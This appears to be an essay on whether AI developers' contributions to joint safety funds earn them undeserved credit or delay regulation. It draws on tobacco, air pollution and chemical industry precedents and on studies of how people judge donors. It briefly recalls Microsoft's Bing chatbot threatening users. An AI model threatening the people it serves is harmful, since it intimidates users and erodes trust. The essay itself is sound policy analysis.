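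The precedent supports the second and fourth steps well, since the companies clearly thought that other people's credibility could protect them. It gives less support to the word "cheaply". The council eventually paid out hundreds of millions of dollars, and it advertised its spending, so the companies apparently believed that the amount impressed people. The list of famous names in the Mississippi trial is closer to the critics' third step, because such a list impresses people without any figures.

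It took decades to close the council down. According to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?*, the 1998 settlement between American states and the companies dissolved it along with two other industry research bodies, and a 2006 verdict barred the companies from rebuilding them. By then many researchers did not want the industry's money. Hedley (2004), in *There is No Scope for Tobacco Funded Research in our Society*, explained one scientific society's objection after two posters at its annual meeting acknowledged a grant from Philip Morris.

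### Where the comparison fails

Campaigners have embraced the tobacco comparison. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, devoted a podcast episode to it, *Mohamed Abdalla on Big Tech, Ethics-washing, and the Threat on Academic Integrity* (2020). Tech Policy Press' *How Silicon Valley Uses Big Tobacco, Pharma and Oil Tactics* claims that technology companies now follow the same strategy as the tobacco committee. Abdalla and Abdalla were more careful. They called the analogy imperfect and said they had chosen it partly to provoke a gut reaction, because academics who hadn't thought about conflicts of interest were dismissing the problem.

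The biggest difference between joint safety funds and the tobacco council is that AI developers publicly say their products may be dangerous. The tobacco council was useful to its founders because it made a settled question look open. OpenAI justified its grant by saying that today's alignment methods may fail on more capable systems, and Anthropic's prospectus warned investors of catastrophic risks to humanity. Research confirming the danger would be consistent with what the developers already say, whereas it would have wrecked the tobacco companies' defence.

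Critics reply that a company can admit to one danger and draw attention away from others. Wilfley and colleagues, citing Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, say that OpenAI's executives stressed catastrophic scenarios and deflected attention from nearer problems such as lost jobs. Green observes that debates on technology ethics tend to focus on how to build a technology better and leave out whether to build it. The joint funds fit that description fairly well, since they pay mostly for ways to test and control AI systems. On this view, they leave out whether the companies should be building the systems at all.

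The point about the funds' scope is fair, but it is a much lesser charge. The tobacco council obscured whether the product killed people, whereas a grant to test whether AI agents can help someone cause mass harm hides nothing, and a bad result would give lawmakers a reason to act. The answer also makes the theory harder to refute. If denying a danger and admitting it both count as washing, a company's statements about danger can't settle whether it is washing, and critics have to show how the company acts when a government proposes binding rules.

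The second difference is that governments take part in one of the funds, the Alignment Project. The AI Security Institute runs it and chooses its grants, whereas lawyers working for the tobacco companies chose the council's. The tobacco comparison fits the AI Safety Fund better, since the AI companies' own industry body manages that fund and no government gives to it.

Critics reply that governments have worked closely with harmful industries before. While the tobacco council existed, the US National Cancer Institute invited tobacco companies to join the group planning its research on a less hazardous cigarette. The Institute believed that the companies wanted safer cigarettes, knew the product better than it did and would cooperate if treated well. Officials could say the same about AI developers today, perhaps with more justification. The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty now requires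 governments to protect their health policies from the industry's commercial interests. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), a study of how AI companies influence regulation, draws lessons from such industries. The AI Accountability Lab's summary of the study mentions separating public from private interests and setting binding rules for contact between government and industry.

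A government's involvement may therefore both improve the choice of research and increase the credit companies get. When the UK government announced that OpenAI and Microsoft had joined its coalition, the headline was a public endorsement that no university could match. Whether that endorsement affects how officials treat the companies is a separate question from whether the grants are good.

Neither difference applies to Whittaker's own comparison, which is between the technology industry and the US military during the Cold War. She says the military shaped academic research and punished people who dissented. It was part of the government and did not need to pretend that weapons were harmless. But it had that influence over academia because it dominated research funding. The joint safety funds are far too small to dominate AI research, and Whittaker's argument applies more strongly to the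 data and computing power that the same companies control.

Abdalla and Abdalla make no claim about technology companies' motives. They could describe what the tobacco companies intended only because lawsuits had exposed internal documents, and in 2021 they had nothing similar for technology companies. The lack of documents isn't evidence of good or bad intent. In their view, repeated contact and dependence on a funder can change what researchers work on even when everyone means well. If they are right, a company can't answer the charge by proving its good faith, because a sincere donor poses the same problem as a cynical one.

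## The defence that the funds pay for worthwhile research

Defenders of the funds can also use the point about sincere and cynical donors. If a donor's motive makes no difference to the danger, it makes none to the research either, because a proof is valid whoever paid for it and why. Defenders have two separate arguments. The first is that the money gets useful work done outside the companies. The second is that companies give partly because people think better of them for it, so the funds will shrink if the public withholds credit.

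### What the money buys

When the Frontier Model Forum launched the AI Safety Fund, it said industry had made AI much more capable over the previous year and academic safety research had to respond. OpenAI justified its grant to the Alignment Project partly by the risk that today's methods will fail to scale. It wanted outsiders to do "uncorrelated work", meaning work that would not fail for the same reasons.

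Suppose two approaches to controlling AI each have a 30% chance of working. If they succeed or fail together because both rest on the same assumption, the chance that at least one works is still 30%. If they are independent, the chance is 51%. The second approach then adds 21 percentage points, even though it is no more likely to work than the first.

There is some evidence that companies leave gaps. Delaney and colleagues, who counted the companies' safety papers, also asked which kinds of research companies have reason to do. They considered a company's reputation, the rules it faces and the usefulness of its products. Three kinds of research had few or no papers and weak incentives:

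- "Model organisms", small AI systems that researchers deliberately make deceptive or otherwise dangerous in order to study them (one paper).
- Multi-agent safety, which concerns the risks when AI systems interact with each other (none).
- Safety by design, the search for systems that are safe because of how they are built (two).

The Alignment Project seems well suited to fill these gaps. Its topics include game theory, which studies how agents interact, and computational complexity theory and cryptography, which could help researchers prove things about AI systems.

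The AI Safety Fund is a weaker example because it concentrates on evaluations, which companies already have strong reasons to develop. The case for it depends on who does the testing. Delaney and colleagues warned that companies might write tests that are too easy to pass, and that testers paid by companies might be lenient to keep their business. They therefore wanted governments and philanthropists to support evaluations however much the companies spend. This is a good reason to fund the research, but not to use the companies' money for it. Having several kinds of donor only partly solves the problem.

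It would help to hear from grantees or advisers who had considered the objections and accepted the money anyway. However, when the UK government announced the February 2026 contributions, it quoted two ministers and an OpenAI vice president, but no researchers. The project's advisers include the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Their involvement suggests they think the research is worth doing, but we can't infer from it whether they think the companies deserve praise for funding it.

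### Whether a good outcome answers the charge

Useful research doesn't refute the critics' claim that the credit developers get may prevent a good law from passing. Even a grant for excellent work could do more harm than good if it helped prevent such a law.

The outcome argument is more effective against the complaint that the gifts are small, because it lets defenders measure a gift by the good it did and not, as critics do, by what the giver sacrificed. A rich man who pays for a village well out of pocket change helps the villagers as much as a poor man who saved for years to build one. By that measure, OpenAI deserves credit for funding about 12 average projects.

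I think that is a reasonable way to give credit, but companies may not like its implications. The public can't credit a company for the good its money did without knowing how much it gave, and Anthropic and Microsoft haven't disclosed their contributions. OpenAI would also have to share the credit with the fund's other donors and with the researchers who did the work.

A donor's motive can't change the result of a published experiment, but it can affect which experiments researchers run. The tobacco council paid for sound cancer biology partly because that kept scientists from studying cigarettes. So the claim that motive doesn't matter holds only if donors can't choose the questions or suppress the answers, which depends on each fund's selection rules.

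### Credit as the reward for giving

*Retailing public goods* (Besley and Ghatak, 2007) showed how companies in a competitive market can afford good works. Economists have long doubted this, since a company that spends money on good works has higher costs than its rivals. A public good benefits people whether or not they pay for it, as clean air and published safety research do. In the paper's model, some customers care about a public good and others are neutral, and companies compete for both.

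Making the product costs c per unit. A company that also supplies an amount θ of the public good with each sale has costs of c + αθ, where α is the cost of one unit of the public good. Each of the n caring customers values the total supply, G, at f(G), and each extra unit is worth less to them than the last. Companies announce their prices and contributions, and customers choose between them. Two kinds of company survive:

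- Some charge c, contribute nothing and sell to neutral customers.
- Others charge c + αθ, contribute θ per sale and sell to caring customers. They set θ so that f′(nθ) = α, where f′ is the value of one more unit to one caring customer.

Customers who care about the contribution get a product they prefer, and other customers are no worse off. In this sense the credit pays for the contribution, because customers who care about it pay a higher price. Besley and Ghatak say the same reasoning applies to workers and investors.

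But the companies give too little. One more unit of the public good benefits all n caring customers, so the ideal amount satisfies nf′(G) = α. Suppose there are 1,000 caring customers, each values the public good at 1,000 × ln(G), and a unit costs £1. The market supplies 1,000 units, with each customer paying an extra £1, while the ideal is a million units. Each customer relies mostly on the others to pay, just as they would if they were giving to charity directly.

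In Besley and Ghatak's model, government spending also displaces company giving pound for pound, and companies give nothing if the government supplies the ideal amount. The Alignment Project doesn't seem to fit the model, since OpenAI and Microsoft joined after public money was already in the fund. One possible reason is that a government fund offers companies public praise, which the model leaves out. When the two companies joined, Deputy Prime Minister David Lammy called their support "invaluable".

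Other evidence suggests that credit matters to AI developers. Delaney and colleagues argued that a reputation for safety helps a company attract customers and talented staff. The launch of the AI Safety Fund suggests that political credit matters too. Earlier in 2023, the Frontier Model Forum's members had made voluntary commitments at the White House, including a pledge to help outsiders find and report flaws in their systems. The Forum called the fund "an important part of fulfilling this commitment", so the companies created it partly to keep a promise to a government. Defenders can cite this as an example of the desire for credit leading companies to fund research, while critics can say the companies were buying political credit. We don't know whether the companies would have given less without the promise.

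Companies may also give because the people running them care about safety. Delaney and colleagues noted that reducing large-scale risks was an important motive in the founding of all three companies they studied. They left values out of their analysis, though, because it was unclear how they would affect research priorities. They also suggested that Anthropic's many interpretability papers might be due more to its history than to commercial incentives. If companies give mostly out of conviction, withholding credit would shrink the funds less than defenders fear.

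The incentive argument is stronger for joint funds than for companies' own research. Credit tends to go to work the public notices, so a company that chose its research for the publicity would neglect some important topics. Microsoft had an obvious reason to stop its Bing chatbot from threatening users again, because the threats had hurt its reputation, but a company that builds a deceptive model in order to study it may only frighten people. In a joint fund, the company gets credit for supporting AI safety in general, and reviewers can spend its money on obscure mathematics.

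### How much credit the argument supports

The incentive argument justifies only enough credit to get the gift made. Suppose a company gives £5.6 million and expects the research to be worth £2 million to its own business. Credit worth £3.6 million is enough to make the gift worthwhile. If the company receives credit worth £50 million, the extra £46.4 million brings the public no benefit, unless the prospect of more credit would have led the company to give more.

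Besley and Ghatak's model doesn't support outsized credit either. In the model, caring customers pay a higher price that exactly covers the company's contribution, so the company makes no profit from giving. This happens because companies compete and customers know how much each one gives. The result may not hold for AI developers, since the field has a few large companies and several of them haven't disclosed their gifts. Besley and Ghatak also noted that companies with market power could spend their excess profits in many ways, including on good causes.

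The argument also depends on who gives the credit. In the model, caring customers choose to pay more and nobody else is worse off. But if officials give a company policy credit in the form of lighter rules, people who never agreed to the exchange may be worse off. The incentive argument is therefore a much better defence of reputational credit than of policy credit.

Besley and Ghatak also found that companies have the greatest advantage over governments and charities in supplying a public good when it comes naturally with the product. For example, a sneaker maker can decide not to use child labour. For an AI developer, the closest equivalent is making its own models safe. A cash grant to university economists is different, because a charity could give the same money. Access to the developer's models and computing power is closer, because outsiders can't easily get it elsewhere. This is a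 reason to donate credits as well as cash, even though credits are hard to value.

### The Health Effects Institute

The defenders' best precedent comes from research on air pollution. In 1977 the US Clean Air Act required vehicle companies to test the health effects of their emissions. The companies and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) were on poor terms, and each side produced science to defend its own position, according to *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence* (Greenbaum, 2022). In 1980 the EPA and the industry created a non-profit, the Health Effects Institute (HEI), to end this. Its founding chair was Archibald Cox, the former Watergate special prosecutor. Dan Greenbaum was HEI's president in 2022.

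HEI normally gets half its core money from the EPA and half from vehicle and engine makers. Several rules limit the influence of both:

- The EPA's administrator and the core industry sponsors agree on the board, but the board appoints the scientific committees without their approval.
- One committee chooses studies by competition, and a separate committee reviews the results.
- Sponsors can suggest priorities for HEI's five-year plans, but they have no part in selecting, overseeing or reviewing studies.
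- HEI publishes all results, positive and negative, with a commentary by the review committee.
- HEI takes no positions on policy, because its board worried that people would read later results as support for an earlier position.

The work started slowly. In its 1986 report *Air Quality Standards*, Congress's audit office, the GAO, counted 49 projects under way at an estimated cost of $15 million, and only four complete. By 2022 Greenbaum could cite nearly 400 studies, reanalyses and reviews.

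The best-known of these concerned the Harvard Six Cities study, which followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years. In 1993 its researchers reported that death rates were 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. A larger study, using American Cancer Society data on 552,138 adults, found a 17% difference. In 1997 the EPA used both studies to support new limits on fine particles, tiny airborne particles that come largely from combustion. Members of Congress and industry challenged the findings, and some demanded the raw data, which the researchers had promised to keep confidential.

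The Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000) describes an independent check that Harvard and the American Cancer Society asked the institute to arrange. An expert panel held a competition and chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa, and Harvard and the society gave the team access to their data. The team first audited the records and repeated the original calculations. It estimated a 28% difference in death rates for the Six Cities study, compared with 26% originally, and 18% for the American Cancer Society study, compared with 17%.

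The team then tested other explanations. Adding factors such as physical activity, lung function and marital status barely changed the results, but the association between fine particles and deaths became weaker when the team allowed for sulfur dioxide or for similarities between neighbouring cities. HEI's reviewers cautioned that no single study of this kind could prove that air pollution caused the deaths. The reanalysis upheld the original findings as associations but left some doubt about which pollutants were responsible.

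This is strong evidence for the outcome argument. Companies helped fund an organisation that confirmed and published a result many in industry had attacked. But the result may have been less unwelcome to HEI's own sponsors than it first appears. Harvard Magazine's *Air quality’s critical impact on U.S. mortality rates* identifies the operators of fossil-fuel power plants as the businesses for which the findings would be costly. HEI's industry sponsors made vehicles and engines, which also produce fine particles, so the sponsors had something to lose, but perhaps not as much.

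A closer equivalent in AI would be a joint fund that gave an outside team full access to a developer's data on a disputed safety question, then published whatever the team found.

HEI gives little support to the incentive argument. The companies joined after the law required them to test their emissions, and they needed research that the EPA would believe. Public praise was probably a minor reason. In the summary of its most famous study, HEI identified its corporate sponsors only as "28 manufacturers and marketers of motor vehicles and engines", whereas the UK government named OpenAI and Microsoft in a headline. Research funding also didn't replace regulation in the US, since the EPA set its fine-particle limits while HEI was operating.

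The EPA awarded HEI $25 million for 2015 to 2020, according to EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019). HEI's accounts (Health Effects Institute, 2025) show that EPA grants for its air pollution programme fell from $4.3 million to $2.2 million in the year to June 2025. Industry contributions, some of which may support other programmes, stayed at about $5.3 million. The EPA also paid $5.1 million for energy research, so government money still made up more than half of HEI's revenue. If the air pollution grants keep falling, however, that programme will rely more on vehicle makers, and its independence will depend more on HEI's rules than on an equal split between its funders.

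## Whether credit depends on the amount given

Critics and defenders make different assumptions about whether outsiders notice how much each company gives. Critics think people see a company's name on a list of donors and don't ask how much it paid, so a token gift earns almost as much credit as a large one. In Besley and Ghatak's model, which supports the defenders' argument about incentives, customers know how much each company gives and reward it accordingly, so a token gift earns little credit and the public has little reason to complain.

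Psychologists and marketing researchers have tested how people judge givers, and economists and management scholars have studied industry programmes that companies join by name. None of this research covered AI developers, so it applies to them only by analogy.

### How people judge larger gifts

In 2014 the psychologists Nadav Klein and Nicholas Epley published experiments on how the size of a gift affects opinions of the giver. In one, concertgoers thought less of a person who paid under the suggested donation than of someone who paid the suggested amount, but they thought no better of a person who paid more. In another, a person found a bag of money and kept part of it before going to the police. The more he kept, the worse participants thought of him. When a person gave award money to charity, giving away a larger share did not improve his ratings.

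A follow-up tested the pattern on 1,240 people in Austria, Britain, China, Denmark, Russia, Turkey and the United States. Each participant read about a man who received a sum worth about $6 and could give any part of it to a stranger. The researchers varied the gift from nothing to the whole sum, in steps of a sixth, and showed each participant only one amount. Participants rated the giver's warmth, meaning traits such as sincerity and caring, on a seven-point scale.

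In all seven countries, participants rated a man who gave nothing worse than one who gave half. Only participants in China rated a man who gave everything better than one who gave half, and those in Turkey rated him worse. American participants did approve of extra generosity, but the link between amount and rating was about a third as strong above the halfway point as below it (standardised slopes of 0.24 and 0.71).

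However, when Klein and Epley let participants compare several givers side by side, the more generous givers got better ratings. So people can appreciate a larger gift, but they tend to need something to compare it with.

Contributions to the joint safety funds are hard to compare because most donors' amounts are unpublished. AI developers also have no agreed equivalent of the suggested donation at the concert, so even a reader who knew that a company had given $1 million would have no obvious standard for judging whether that was stingy.

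These results only partly support the critics. The givers were individuals with a few dollars. Half of $6 is an obvious fair share, but nobody expects a company to give away half its revenue. The experiments also measured warmth, which may matter less to a regulator or a corporate customer than to someone choosing a friend.

Donors may also lose approval by making themselves known. The medieval Jewish philosopher Maimonides ranked charitable gifts partly by whether the giver and the recipient knew each other's identity, and *Maimonides' Ladder* explored this idea in experiments. Observers disapproved of donors who revealed their identity, and in one experiment even a gift a hundred times larger did not make up for it. In another, observers disapproved of donations that they themselves would have preferred to receive.

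This counts against the critics' view that a company gains by having its name on the list. It also fits the defenders' point that the researchers who receive the money may see a gift differently from onlookers. But a company contributing to a joint fund differs a lot from a person giving money to a stranger, and most people expect companies to publicise their good works.

### When a company spends more on publicity than on the cause

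In experiments on corporate giving, companies gained credit despite that expectation. Yoon, Gürhan-Canli and Schwarz (2006), in *The Effect of Corporate Social Responsibility Activities on Companies With Bad Reputations*, asked American students to rate companies from 1 to 7. Some students read only a description of the company. Others also learned, from either the company's own advertisement or an independent source, that it supported a charity.

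The first experiment had 128 participants and an invented Belgian cigarette maker. The second had 124 participants and used Exxon, which the researchers described as the worst company in its industry on the environment. The average ratings were:

| Company and cause | No gift mentioned | Gift, from the company's advertisement | Gift, from an independent source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarette maker, cancer charity | 3.27 | 2.31 | 3.45 |
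| Cigarette maker, environmental charity | 3.27 | 3.46 | 4.38 |
| Exxon, environmental charity | 3.24 | 2.03 | 3.12 |
| Exxon, cancer charity | 3.24 | 3.61 | 5.13 |

Each company lost credit when it advertised its support for a cause that its own business harmed. It gained credit only when the cause was unrelated and an independent source reported the gift. The differences between the other four ratings and the "no gift" rating could be due to chance.

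The third experiment, with 139 participants, varied the size of a company's gift and its advertising budget. The researchers told some participants that an invented tobacco company had given $18.3 million to a cancer charity and spent $2.1 million on advertising the gift, and told others the reverse. The company's rating rose from 3.27 to 4.17 when it gave more than it spent on advertising, and fell to 1.63 when it spent more on advertising. The rating of an invented maker of nicotine patches, a company with a good reputation, rose from 5.65 to 6.30 in the first case and fell to 4.21 in the second. Both companies were rated lower when they gave $2.1 million and spent far more to advertise it than when they gave nothing.

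This is weaker evidence that amounts matter than it looks, because the researchers swapped the gift and publicity figures instead of comparing a $2.1 million gift with an $18.3 million gift at the same advertising budget. The design therefore can't separate the effects of the two amounts. The researchers also gave participants rankings of thirty companies, in which the company came fourth on one measure and 28th on the other. Klein and Epley's results suggest that the rankings accounted for some of the effect. The students were also split into six groups, so each average is based on about 23 of them.

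Avon, the cosmetics company, had a similar experience outside the laboratory. In 2002 activists complained that about 40% of the money donors gave through its breast cancer walks went to marketing, administration and other costs. Avon cancelled the walks the next year. People can react strongly to how a company divides the money once someone tells them.

The results for a cause close to the company's business should worry AI developers more than they worry the critics. A developer that pays for AI safety research is more like a cigarette maker funding cancer research than a cigarette maker funding nature conservation. If the pattern carried over, OpenAI would have gained nothing when the UK government reported its grant and lost something when OpenAI announced the grant itself, so it would not have received outsized credit in either case.

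This pattern may not carry over to AI developers. Yoon and colleagues chose companies that their participants already disliked, and opinion of AI developers is probably more mixed. Supporting a related cause did improve the rating of a nicotine patch maker, as long as it spent much more on the gift than on the advertising. OpenAI would do well on that measure, since an announcement on its own website costs almost nothing compared with $7.5 million. Its most valuable publicity, the government's headline, was free, so readers of the headline had no advertising budget to hold against the company.

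Participants in all three experiments assumed that the companies wanted to improve their image (averages of 6.3 to 6.6 out of 7), yet the companies still gained credit under some conditions. Defenders therefore can't rely on public scepticism to keep credit in proportion to the gift.

### Membership without extra effort

Industry programmes offer evidence of another kind, because a company joins by name and then decides how much effort to make.

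The American chemical industry created one of the best-known programmes, Responsible Care, in October 1989. The share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell through the 1980s, from 30% to 14% by 1990, partly because of a disaster at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, that killed thousands. The industry's trade association required its members to adopt ten principles and more than 100 management practices. It told them to reduce waste, for example, but not by how much. Companies assessed their own progress each year, and the association had expelled none for falling short.

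King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. They used federal records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. They weighted chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size and type. At the start of the programme, members tended to be larger and better known than other companies. They also tended to pollute more than their peers.

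King and Lenox found no evidence that members cut their emissions faster than non-members. In some of their models, members improved more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when the models allowed for lasting differences between companies, so King and Lenox were cautious about claiming that the programme did harm. They also acknowledged that members might have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully. The industry's total emissions, weighted for toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period, so members did improve, though no more than they might have without the programme.

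King and Lenox's explanation was that a shared standard can work as a smoke screen. If companies respond to public pressure in their own ways, outsiders can tell which ones are serious. Once they all sign the same code, they look alike, and poor performers can share in the others' good reputation. King and Lenox noted that some managers of socially responsible investment funds already rewarded companies for adopting such standards.

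Responsible Care continued to receive praise after the study appeared in 2000. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported the industry's reply that a world summit in Johannesburg had recognised the programme as one of the leading initiatives of its kind. The industry also pointed to a modernised management system and a mandatory security programme that third parties would check. King believed the study had helped improve Responsible Care. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, he cited a federal government report that credited the research with a direct role in the improvement. If so, outside measurement made membership more meaningful than it had been before.

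A later programme shows that companies can differ in what they do as members of the same scheme. From 1995 to 2000 the US Department of Energy and the electricity industry ran Climate Challenge, which asked utilities to reduce greenhouse gas emissions. Each utility chose its own commitments and could leave at any time without penalty. *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* (Delmas and Montes-Sancho, 2009) covers 132 utilities that produced 61% of the country's electricity.

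Utilities that joined at the opening ceremony in March 1995 cut their emissions significantly more than those that stayed out. Utilities that joined later did not, and participants as a whole did no better than non-participants. The late joiners had also invested much less in environmental improvements. Delmas and Montes-Sancho called this symbolic cooperation, meaning that a company joins an agreement without making the agreed changes. Joining late was attractive partly because it associated a company with utilities already making an effort.

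Staying out also drew criticism. Nine months after the ceremony, the Council on Economic Priorities, a non-profit, put Virginia Power on a list of the country's worst polluters, citing its failure to join Climate Challenge and its lack of a formal environmental policy. The council judged the company partly by whether it had joined, although joining was a weak indicator of emissions.

Neither study measured what the public thought of the companies. King and Lenox assumed, plausibly but without testing it, that membership brought some legitimacy. The studies are better evidence that outsiders could learn little about a company's conduct from its membership than that membership misled them.

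The comparison with joint safety funds is also loose. A utility could join Climate Challenge and do nothing, whereas a company that joins a fund must give something, and researchers can spend even a small gift. The pattern of early and late joiners doesn't fit either, since OpenAI joined the Alignment Project half a year after its launch, yet its gift was large by the fund's standards. The smoke screen does carry over, because a list of names without amounts makes a large donor and a small one look alike.

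### Why a company might give the minimum

A simple model shows how a flat reward for being listed would affect giving. Let m be the smallest gift that gets a company onto the list of donors, L the value to the company of being on the list, and s the value of the extra credit it earns for each dollar above m. A company that gives g dollars, where g is at least m, ends up with a net gain of

L + s(g − m) − g.

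Each extra dollar earns the company s, so if s is less than 1, its net gain falls by 1 − s for every dollar above the minimum, m. The company therefore gives exactly m, or nothing if L is smaller than m.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that being listed as a donor is worth $20 million in credit, the minimum gift is $1 million and each further dollar earns 30 cents of credit. A company that gives $1 million gains a net $19 million. If it gives $7.5 million, it gets $21.95 million of credit and gains a net $14.45 million. It would still come out ahead with any gift up to about $28 million, but it gains most by giving the minimum. The $1 million donor gets $20 of credit for each dollar, while the $7.5 million donor gets less than $3.

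Now suppose the public has a standard in mind, as the concertgoers did. People think a company of this size ought to give $10 million, and the company loses $1.50 of credit for each dollar it falls short. Above $10 million, each extra dollar earns it 30 cents of credit, as before.

| Gift | Net gain with no standard | Net gain with a $10 million standard |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $19 million | $5.5 million |
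| $7.5 million | $14.45 million | $8.75 million |
| $10 million | $12.7 million | $10 million |
| $20 million | $5.7 million | $3 million |

The company now gives $10 million, ten times as much as before. The value of the listing and the reward for unusual generosity are the same in both cases. Only the penalty for falling short has changed, and Klein and Epley's experiments suggest that people are much more willing to penalise stinginess than to reward generosity.

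The model leaves out any benefit the company gets from the research itself. If each dollar of research is worth r to the company, it will give more than the minimum only when s + r is greater than 1. With s at 0.3, each dollar of research would have to be worth more than 70 cents to the company, which is a high value for published work that its rivals can also use. A company whose leaders care about safety for its own sake might value it that highly. A gift well above the minimum is therefore some evidence that a company's leaders care about safety, provided that outsiders know the minimum.

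Secrecy also affects the calculation, because s is zero for a company that doesn't publish the amount it gave. Companies have a reason to publish generous contributions and withhold minimal ones, so a reader might suspect that the unpublished contributions of Anthropic and Microsoft were small. That inference is weak, though, because the philanthropic donors haven't published their amounts either, and they have less to gain from secrecy.

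OpenAI's £5.6 million fits more than one version of the model. The company may value the research, it may have expected extra credit for a published sum, or the UK government may have wanted a large gift before it would name the company in a headline. Knowing the companies' unpublished amounts would help decide between these explanations, because in the simplest version gifts should cluster near the minimum.

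### How the press treated the $10 million

In October 2023, Mobile World Live, a telecoms news site, repeated the companies' announcement of the AI Safety Fund without comparing the sum with anything. The Decoder's short item *AI Safety gets a push from Chris Meserole* also gave the total without a comparison.

Gizmodo called the $10 million "paltry", noting that Microsoft had put billions into OpenAI and that Amazon had recently invested $4 billion in Anthropic, 400 times the size of the fund. It added that philanthropic organisations had paid part of the money, and it doubted that the fund's advisers would include many real sceptics. It concluded that the fund let the companies carry on as before.

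Three articles can't show how the press as a whole responded, but the contrast fits the experiments. The two articles without a comparison presented the amount neutrally, and the one with a comparison presented it as an embarrassment. The comparison may not have caused the hostility, since a writer who already distrusted the companies would have looked for a large number to set beside the small one.

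The two neutral reports didn't praise the companies either. If the reports earned them any credit, it came from showing the companies' names next to the words "AI safety" to readers who had no reason to think about the amount given. That credit may be worth very little per reader, but the critics' charge holds if it is worth more in total than the gift cost. This is impossible to judge because the amounts are unpublished.

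### OpenAI's promise of computing power

Publishing an amount may not help much if outsiders can't tell whether the company gave it. In July 2023, five months before it launched its Fast Grants, OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling AI systems more capable than people. A new team would lead the work, and the computing power would be spread over four years. The promise was for OpenAI's own research rather than a joint fund, but it was far larger than any gift to the funds, and its figure was easy to understand.

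In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never come close to providing the promised share and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned that month and wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI broke up the team.

The 20% pledge was also less generous than it sounded, because it applied only to the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge, the promised amount would have become a smaller share of its total computing power every year as it bought more.

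For almost a year, anyone who gave OpenAI credit for the promise was relying on a number that only people inside the company could check. That supports the critics, since a company can announce a larger amount without spending more if nobody measures what it delivers. It also favours cash gifts to a fund that somebody else runs. When OpenAI gave £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, the AI Security Institute was the recipient and would have known if the money had not arrived.

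## Whether the credit weakens or delays regulation

A developer benefits most from a good reputation when governments are deciding whether to regulate it. Pre-emption is voluntary action by an industry that reduces the demand for binding rules or the chance of getting them. If contributions to joint safety funds work this way, the harm goes beyond undeserved praise, because the public would lose a useful law, or wait longer for it, in return for a few million dollars of research.

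### How voluntary action can prevent a rule

Campaigning for a law takes time and money, so people have reason to do it only if they expect to gain more than they spend. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) used an economic model to argue that companies can exploit this by restraining themselves just enough that a campaign is no longer worthwhile. Companies in this model keep consumers out of politics by making them better off, whereas an established company usually keeps rivals out of its market by making entry less rewarding.

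Suppose, to simplify, that a law would be worth £100 million to the public and that a campaign certain to secure it would cost £30 million. The public would gain £70 million by campaigning, so the companies' voluntary action would have to be worth at least that much to the public to prevent the campaign. A £5 million gift would be enough only if the campaign cost £95 million or more, in which case the public would gain at most £5 million by campaigning.

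When companies act voluntarily to pre-empt regulation, the public isn't hurt if people judge the action correctly. They get as much as they would have got by campaigning for regulation, and everyone avoids the cost of the campaign. But the public loses if people give the companies too much credit. If they think a £5 million gift is worth £70 million, 14 times its true value, they don't campaign and lose £65 million.

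The public can also lose out without anyone making a mistake, because campaigners usually bear the whole cost of a campaign and get only part of the benefit. Suppose an organised group would receive a tenth of the law's £100 million value and spend £8 million campaigning for it, for a gain of £2 million. Voluntary action worth £20 million to the whole public would give the group the same £2 million, so it would have no reason to keep campaigning. The public would get £20 million instead of £92 million, the law's value minus the cost of the campaign. AI safety campaigns probably resemble this case more than the first one, since a few non-profits do much of the work and everybody would share the benefit.

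Maxwell and colleagues also had evidence that companies reduced their releases of toxic chemicals when the threat of regulation grew, which the economists measured by the rise in membership of conservation groups. By analogy, a gift to a safety fund may be a sign that the threat of regulation is working. The AI Safety Fund began partly to keep a promise made at the White House, which fits that reading.

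A later theoretical paper, *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, modelled companies, activists and a regulator who respond to one another over a long period. In the model, the possibility of self-regulation saved the cost of administering rules but also delayed them. Without an active regulator, companies restrained themselves to prevent or end boycotts, which helped activists and hurt companies. With an active regulator, companies gained and activists lost. By this reasoning, a voluntary gift is more likely to harm the public where the government was ready to act than where it was not.

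None of these models concerns research grants. The companies in them restrain their own conduct, for example by polluting less, whereas a developer can give money to a fund without restraining its conduct. For the gift to have the same effect on regulation, voters or officials would have to accept research funding as a substitute for changing how the company builds and releases its AI models.

### Experiments on voters, activists and officials

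Researchers can test whether modest measures satisfy people. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ran experiments to measure how companies' voluntary environmental programmes affected demand for regulation among three groups that press for environmental rules: voters, activists and government officials. The National Audubon Society, an American bird conservation group, helped them reach the activists.

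Relatively modest programmes made voters, activists and officials less inclined to seek stricter government rules. The result is least surprising for voters, who may know little about an industry and have no time to find out. Activists and officials should be harder to satisfy, so the effect on them is awkward for defenders of the funds.

The experiments do not show that the participants were mistaken. Someone who drops a demand for a strict law after hearing of a voluntary programme may be overrating the programme, or may have decided that the extra benefit of a law isn't worth fighting for. The critics' charge holds only if people are overrating the programme, or at least if the campaigning group ignores everyone else's interests.

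Malhotra and colleagues found the strongest effect when every company in an industry joined. The joint safety funds fall well short of that. Four companies founded the AI Safety Fund and four appear among the Alignment Project's backers, but Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, which also build advanced models, are in neither group. An official who wanted a reason for a law could point to their absence.

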